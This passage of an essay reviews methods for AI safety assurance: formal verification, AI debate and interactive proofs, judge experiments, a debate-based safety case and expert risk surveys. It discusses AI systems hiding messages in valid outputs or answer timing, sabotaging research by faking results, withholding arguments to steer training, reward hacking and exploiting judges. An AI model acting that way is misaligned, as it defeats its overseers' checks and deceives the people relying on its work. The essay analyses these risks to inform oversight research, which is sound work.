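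Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that time examining the threats directly. He thinks proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

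Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed to calculate which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and secure hardware would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. This is feasible because comparing a sequence with a list is easy to specify. But the board then decides which sequences are safe, and the proof only ensures that the machine follows the list. The 2023 paper was more ambitious and described AI design systems that would refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans".

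Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. How much this approach helps depends on the source of the uncertainty. A proof removes most of the doubt about whether a complicated program ever sends data to the wrong address, because that is mostly a question of deduction, but it removes very little of the doubt about whether a piece of advice will harm its reader, because that depends almost entirely on facts about the reader.

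They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that a model good enough for verification is possible. The AI system only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

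Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced and called the agenda "vaporware" in another comment on the post. He added that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. That objection is weak, since the monitor checks the correspondence assumption, which the guarantee takes for granted. It is harder to dismiss his complaint that advocates point to closed and well-understood domains when discussing feasibility but speak of advanced AI in general when discussing importance.

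### Which uses survive

Ammann concedes much of this in her reply. She does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open, and she considers it less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people's choices. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since such systems could act through channels that no model contains. She recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains, and secure hardware and software, and argues that many narrow applications together could protect society broadly.

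An AI system might still hide a message in a solution that passes every check, for example in the order of items on a delivery schedule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The system can then either give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so engineers would have to add requirements, such as the lowest cost with ties broken alphabetically. These requirements make the problem harder to solve. The time the system takes to answer could also carry a message.

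The case for a guarantee is strongest where engineers already trust their models, can measure the harm and can intercept every action. A grid controller qualifies if it has limits on voltage and a backup that can take over. So does a DNA synthesiser with an approved list, if nobody can bypass the hardware. For a supply chain, a guarantee could cover shortages of a medicine as long as demand stays within a stated range, though a war or an epidemic might push demand outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI-designed interventions that would verifiably stabilise the climate. That seems much less realistic, because no one can test a climate model under an intervention that has never happened.

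The office agent can have a guarantee about where its email goes. If it also writes research reports for the directors, any harm from the reports depends on whether they are true and what the directors do after reading them. No gatekeeper has an adequate model of either, so somebody has to judge the reports, and that person may have less expertise than the system that wrote them.

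## Interactive proofs and debate between AI systems

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, much as a director who can't check a research report can still question its author. The verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier must reject a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover answers.

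Suppose an assistant tells a colour-blind director that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The director hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. An assistant who sees a difference always answers correctly. If the balls have the same colour, the assistant can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the director can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

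IP is the class of questions whose answers a prover can establish in this way to a verifier limited to polynomial time. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, which means that such a verifier can check the answer to any question an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding the answer takes exponentially long. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, for example by replacing "and" with multiplication, so that the prover's claims are about polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 5x. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points. If the prover gives a false polynomial of this kind and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the chance of missing the error is at most one in ten million.

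This method doesn't work when the question depends on human judgement. The verifier would have to evaluate the question at values other than true and false, and a lawyer can't judge whether a clause is fair if "the tenant has signed" has a truth value of 17. Complexity theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a 2025 proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

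### Debating a sum

A second prover that argues the opposite side removes this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge, who decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the office agent reports the total of 2²⁰ invoices (a little over a million), and the director has time to look at only one invoice. The true total is £50,000,000, but the agent, here called the claimant, says it is £50,000,300. A second AI system challenges this figure.

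1. The claimant states a subtotal for each half of the list. If the two don't add up to the claimed total, the claimant loses at once.
2. Because the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The challenger names a half with a wrong subtotal.
3. The claimant splits that half in two and states new subtotals, and the debate continues in the same way.

After 20 halvings, one invoice is left. The claimant says it is for £340, but the director reads it and finds £40, so the claimant loses. The director has done 20 additions and read one invoice. If that was the only invoice the claimant misstated, checking one at random would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. If the total is right and the claimant gives correct subtotals, the challenger cannot win.

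Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers in an exponentially long range. They prove that for every PSPACE question there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. If one system may present evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept, and the questions that can be decided this way form the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y. Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every", and a polynomial number of them gives PSPACE. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it still holds if H consults an oracle.

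*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to read only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. If n is a million, log₂ n is about 20, though the theorem allows for a constant multiple of that.

These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and say the proposal rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a dispute about a proof in a field they have never studied. In an early test, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier. The classifier was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when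 it saw six random pixels, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger in the invoice debate can add up every invoice, but in harder cases a challenger may know that a claim is false without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in debates between people.

Let x be the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and suppose the claimant says that x is prime. The claimant divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor of x. The challenger can run a quick test which shows that x is not prime, so it knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But it would have to factor x to identify a false one, and factoring such numbers is hard enough that RSA encryption relies on it. The challenger can therefore only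 guess, and it would have to guess correctly in round after round.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid the problem by making the claimant write out the whole argument, so that the challenger only has to find a step that doesn't follow. The honest side then needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more.

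*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version of debate for judgements that vary from person to person. At each step the claimant states a probability, for instance that 70% of lawyers would accept a clause. The challenger either accepts it or objects, and after an objection the verifier asks the human oracle about that one probability. The disadvantage is length, because the claimant has to write everything out. For a large program, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, whereas the halving method explores only one branch of the argument.

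### Stable arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human judges. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses if it is wrong.

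If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a probability of 90%. A prover that picks one at random and says its probability is too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing. The prover's starting reward also depends on the probability the estimator gives the original claim, which is near zero. An obfuscated argument therefore earns the prover almost nothing.

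A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, the estimator can again give each subclaim a probability of 90% and the conclusion a probability of zero. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on any subclaim, so the prover can win very little by challenging a subclaim's estimate.

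The stability condition excludes arguments that allow this. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε when the answers to its subclaims change at random, each with probability at most ε. This bound must hold for every ε, however the changes are coordinated.

| Argument | Smallest change that overturns it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in which all 99 steps must hold | 1 of the 99 steps | 99 |
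| A drug works because 50 of 99 studies favour it | 1 of the 50 favourable studies | 50 |
| A drug works because two thirds of studies favour it | A quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |

In the last row, ρ stays at about 4 regardless of the number of studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement where people make imprecise judgements, and suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean.

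Their theorem has two parts. If an honest prover knows the answers and can split the claim stably through d levels, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument makes the method useless for that question but doesn't make lying profitable.

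The estimator in this theorem may be hard to obtain. Its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, and this factor is about a billion for q = 10. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the true answers at every step. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the preprint's main theorem, which had defined stability using the wrong probabilities.

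*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The prover says which subclaims are true. The challenger can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when most do not. Then at least a sixth of all the papers are misreported, and a challenger who picks at random from the supposed supporters has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported paper. Over five such levels, the chance of exposing the lie is at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would expose it with 99% probability. With 99 papers per level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

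This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^d queries. To handle less stable arguments, researchers will have to assume more about how people judge.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough when a computation's result would stay the same even if any fraction ε of the human answers changed. The verifier then checks roughly 1/ε answers, or around a hundred when ε is 1%. Their most efficient version relies on cryptography, so its guarantee covers only provers limited to polynomial time.

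Real arguments may not be stable. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater misreads which disease a drug is for, no number of studies will correct the conclusion. AISI asks whether something like the error correction used in computing could make such arguments stable. It also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, since sixty favourable studies may all use the same faulty data. Other open problems include systematic human error, the amount of computing the estimator needs, and exploration hacking, in which a system withholds its best arguments so that training won't reinforce them.

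### Experiments with human and model judges

The theorems assume that the judge is a reliable procedure, so experiments are needed to test whether debate helps actual judges. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gathered judgements from 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as past American policy on supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

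| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People in groups, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

After a debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 also fell just short of significance. In panels of similar models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is a bad sign for companies that want to replace human judges with cheaper models.

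*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when model judges benefit from debate. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with hearing only the solver, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Because the study tested only five pairings, these conditions are still a plausible hypothesis.

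Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, because a single critique supplied nearly all of the benefit. The theorems get their power from following a dispute through many levels, and an experiment in which one round is enough hardly tests that process. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

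A lone prover can also mislead a weaker model. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet was told to be more strategic, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment tested only these two prescribed strategies, and a prover that learned from its failures might succeed more often.

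Developers can use debate to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution to a problem, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI system's ratings. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

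### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a company would have to show before relying on this method. They imagine an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

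| Claim the company must defend | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate close to optimally | A way to show that the agent isn't withholding good arguments |
| Good debating means that answers are nearly always correct | Stable arguments for real research questions, and few systematic errors by human judges or by the models that imitate them |
| The error rate stays low in use | Tests that continued training keeps up with new kinds of question |
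| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and proof that separate runs can't coordinate |

For the last claim, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, so the company should expect about ten bad actions per run. If sabotage requires at least a hundred, ten is well below the threshold, but if one is enough, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, because a scheming agent would make its errors where they do the most damage and where the judge can't see them.

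Nobody yet knows how to get the evidence in the first row, and the experiments with judges offer limited support for the second row. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the wider practice of writing safety cases mainly to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them from the design stage onwards.

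### Correct answers and safe actions

Even if all four claims held, they would guarantee only that the agent answers most questions correctly. An office agent could still pay a thief and then truthfully report the payment to anyone who asked. To prevent this, the company could hold a debate about each action before the agent takes it, as Irving and colleagues suggest. But the answer to "is this the right thing to do?" depends on what the company wants. Debate relies on a judge's opinion in place of the formula for niceness that Aaronson finds missing, and the judge may be mistaken about the consequences or biased about the values. Buhl and colleagues leave questions of value out of their sketch for now.

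A problem may also have many correct answers. An agent could choose a design that meets every requirement but has a weakness it can use later, and defend that choice without making a false statement, as with the delivery schedule that hides a message. AISI lists this as a separate unsolved problem. One idea is to force the agent to choose at random among equally good solutions.

The guarantee also permits occasional errors. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time and makes 1,000 payments a day will get about one wrong each day. The company can retrain the agent afterwards, which is good enough for small payments but not for actions that nobody can reverse. Buhl and colleagues say that for such high-stakes uses, the company would need separate evidence that the agent would still behave well if training stopped. They also leave open how far honest answers would lead to safe actions, even with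 that evidence.

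## Expert opinion and how to weigh it against a proof

No proof or test can establish whether companies will build an agent that escapes human control, or how much harm it would do. People who have to make decisions anyway often ask experts. The answers vary greatly depending on which experts they ask and how they word the question.

### Surveys of AI danger

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a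 capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who misjudges the pace of progress will therefore misjudge the risk as well. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, while someone who gave it a 75% chance would put the risk at 8%.

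The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the general public 35%.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of the national-security specialists surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The 111 respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who expects a 1% risk and would tolerate 0.5% gives the same answer as someone who expects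 50% and would tolerate 40%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey.

For the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. A random subset of 1,321 estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

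The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 1% and a tenth person says 70%, the median is 1% and the mean is 7.9%. Quoting only the median hides the answer of the tenth person, who may be wrong but may also know something the others don't.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Answers to the extinction questions varied less with wording. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports medians of 5% or 10% for every version in 2023.

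### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate researchers' concern.

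AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. It also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot explain the result.

This is a good answer to the objection that worried researchers dominated the sample, but it can't show what the researchers who didn't respond think. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 15%, which it considers typical or high for a survey of this kind. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, the survey directly shows that view among only about 7.5% of the researchers it contacted. To extend the result to the rest, we have to assume that their views are similar.

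A self-selected audience can give a very different answer from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the extinction question to people attending a Harvard event about AI. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The attendees' interest in the subject probably explains much of the gap, though the wording also differed slightly and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, when AI was less advanced.

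### The forecasting record

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 2100, but many of the people who made such forecasts also made shorter-term ones. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Across this result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

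One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is unreliable. A good forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI. The participants also overestimated progress in another technology, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by machines. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

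AI's progress in mathematics surprised the forecasters again in 2026. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as the work of 10,000 autonomous agents.

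The experts' 2027 forecast may still score well. The question counts a problem as solved only when it is recognized by the Clay institute, whose rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Some experts gave low probabilities because they correctly accounted for this delay, while others wrongly thought that the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current AI could not make. The 10% median reflects both reasons, so it should not be read as a measure of AI's mathematical ability.

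One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. A different company solved one first, but the remark was more informative than many forecasters assumed, even though Hassabis has an interest in making AI sound impressive.

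Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
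| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics but badly wrong about money and public opinion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Predicting what AI can do is evidently easier than predicting how it will affect the world, and forecasts of danger require both.

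LEAP's experts were still underestimating AI progress in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

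Even if experts give too little weight to rapid progress, they don't necessarily underestimate the danger, because they may also be wrong, in either direction, about the risk in each scenario. We also can't tell from their track record which experts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was not significantly correlated with beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate in the short term, but Kauk notes that their estimates of existential risk differed roughly tenfold.

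### What specialists think of theory

Surveys about the danger of AI don't cover whether theory can reduce it. *Expert Survey* comes closer, because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 53 specialists in 2025 to each rate some of 105 research areas for importance and tractability, meaning how likely work on an area is to succeed. Six of the ten approaches rated most promising were about testing for dangerous capabilities. The specialists also favoured monitoring agents and studying how several agents behave together. They considered access control and the protection of model weights important but hard to make progress on.

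The preference for testing is understandable, since a test can produce a result within months. But ratings of tractability go out of date quickly. The specialists gave theirs before two researchers used AI agents to verify the xv6 operating system in 2026. Each of the 53 specialists also rated only some of the 105 areas, so a few people's opinions could change an area's rank.

RAND surveyed 23 experts in formal methods, which include formal verification, for a study published in 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study aimed to determine whether these methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. People who verify software for a living are well placed to judge how much work a proof would take and which parts of a system it would leave out. But their choice of career may incline them to favor verification, and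 they have no special knowledge of whether the model running on that infrastructure will deceive its users. People who study trained networks are better placed to answer that question, though they may know little about proofs.

### What agreement is worth

A reader can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. Complexity theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption for more than twenty years, but a single proof refuted it, and nobody needed to average that proof with earlier opinions. Rewording a theorem without changing its meaning also doesn't affect whether it is true, whereas the forecasts for tasks and occupations depended on how the question was worded.

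Experts can use knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer who has trained many models may suspect that something is wrong with a new one long before being able to say what. That suspicion cannot be part of a proof unless somebody turns it into a premise. Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reach their judgements independently, but AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often work for the same few companies.

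A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, 2,778 researchers are worth about ten independent ones. Asking another 10,000 would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

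Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question and found an extreme case of agreement. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among the researchers. In their explanations, 18% mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources. The models were probably trained on what people have written about the question, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from those surveys. More expensive models gave somewhat higher answers, which might reflect better judgement or differences in what developers trained them on.

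Interests can bias experts in several directions. A company's staff may want to believe their product is safe, or may gain attention by describing it as dangerously powerful. A safety researcher finds it easier to raise money when people are worried. None of this proves a particular judgement wrong, and the people with the strongest interests are often the only ones who have seen the unreleased models.

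### When to defer and when to follow the argument

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. For AI danger, a layperson has to rely mainly on the arguments, because the other four are less helpful than usual. The short-term record does not favour either side, many of the experts who agree are not independent, and almost everybody has some interest in the answer. A researcher with good credentials, such as publications at a leading conference, is good at AI research but may be poor at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

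The case for deferring to experts anyway is that laypeople are bad at judging technical arguments. Yao's false claim about how rare safe networks are comes with definitions, a theorem and an experiment, and a reader without the mathematics would struggle to find the error. Someone who accepts every argument they can't refute will end up believing the most fluent author. This problem will get worse as language models get better at writing persuasive arguments.

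But the answer can depend on whom one defers to. Deferring to the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gives 5%, while deferring to the Harvard audience gives about 50%. An official source is not always safer to trust, since a reader who believed NIST's announcement about guardrails would have believed something that its proof did not establish.

It helps to defer to others on parts of an argument instead of on its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that the company's mail filter keeps every customer record inside the company. A proof checker can determine whether that conclusion follows from the premises, and neither a famous critic nor a large survey should change the answer. The company should judge whether the formal rule expresses what it wants, with help from somebody who can read the notation. On whether the agent can also send calendar invitations, an AI researcher who has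 never seen the office should defer to the person who runs its computers.

Laypeople can do more to check a proof's premises than they might expect. They can ask what the premises are, who outside the project has checked each one, and what observation would show that a premise is false. They may also know a relevant fact that the experts don't, for example, that the accounts department forwards all its mail to an outside bookkeeper.

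This method works poorly for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The claim depends on many uncertain premises about technology, companies and governments, and no one is an expert on all of them. It seems better to consider the full range of expert opinion than to rely on one expert or one argument. A range from 0% to 70% makes it hard to justify acting as though the risk were certainly zero or certainly overwhelming, though it doesn't establish what the risk is.

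### The chance that an argument is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg provided a way to combine a proof with doubts about it in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was extremely small. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The total probability is

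P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) · P(flawed).

Suppose a proof limits an AI system's risk of serious harm to 10⁻⁶. Its assumptions have a 5% chance of being false, and if they are false, the system causes serious harm 10% of the time. The total risk is then at most

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005,

or about 5,000 times the proved figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility that the assumptions are false. A better proof that reduced 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would make almost no difference, whereas halving the doubt about the assumptions would halve the total risk.

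The proof is still valuable. If the system would otherwise have caused serious harm 10% of the time, the proof justifies lowering the estimate twentyfold, to 0.5%, but not to one in a million.

Ord and his co-authors distinguish between mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model and in the calculation. A proof checker removes most mistakes in the calculation, but it doesn't correct false assumptions about the world. In Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction.

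The 5% and the 10% are guesses, and with large enough guesses anyone could make any activity look dangerous. The formula does not prevent this, but it shows which guesses need defending. One is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For a pocket calculator this is practically zero, because the calculator would be harmless even if the argument that it can't take over the world turned out to be flawed. The probability is much higher for an agent that can break into computer systems.

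The chance that a proof rests on a false assumption is also hard to estimate from experience. If the assumptions of 60 similar proofs had all turned out to be true, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million such proofs. Until engineers have a long record of this kind, the 5% is an expert's judgement, and the final figure is no more certain.

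A second argument can reduce the total risk if it does not share the first one's assumptions. Suppose two arguments each limit the risk to 10⁻⁶ and each has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed with probability 0.05² = 0.25%, and the total risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.025%. But if both assume that the agent has no access to the calendar, and this assumption has a 2% chance of being false, the total risk is at least 0.2%. Engineers should look for a second argument that would still hold if the first one's premises were false, such as one based on a physical limit on the damage the system could do.

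### Safety cases

A safety case can record all of these judgements. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs in Britain have written safety cases for decades. Each one starts with a main claim about a particular system in a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then see which claims depend on proofs, which on tests and which on somebody's opinion.

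Suppose the company claims that its office agent has less than a 1% chance of leaking a customer record within a year. The doubts in this table are made up for illustration.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
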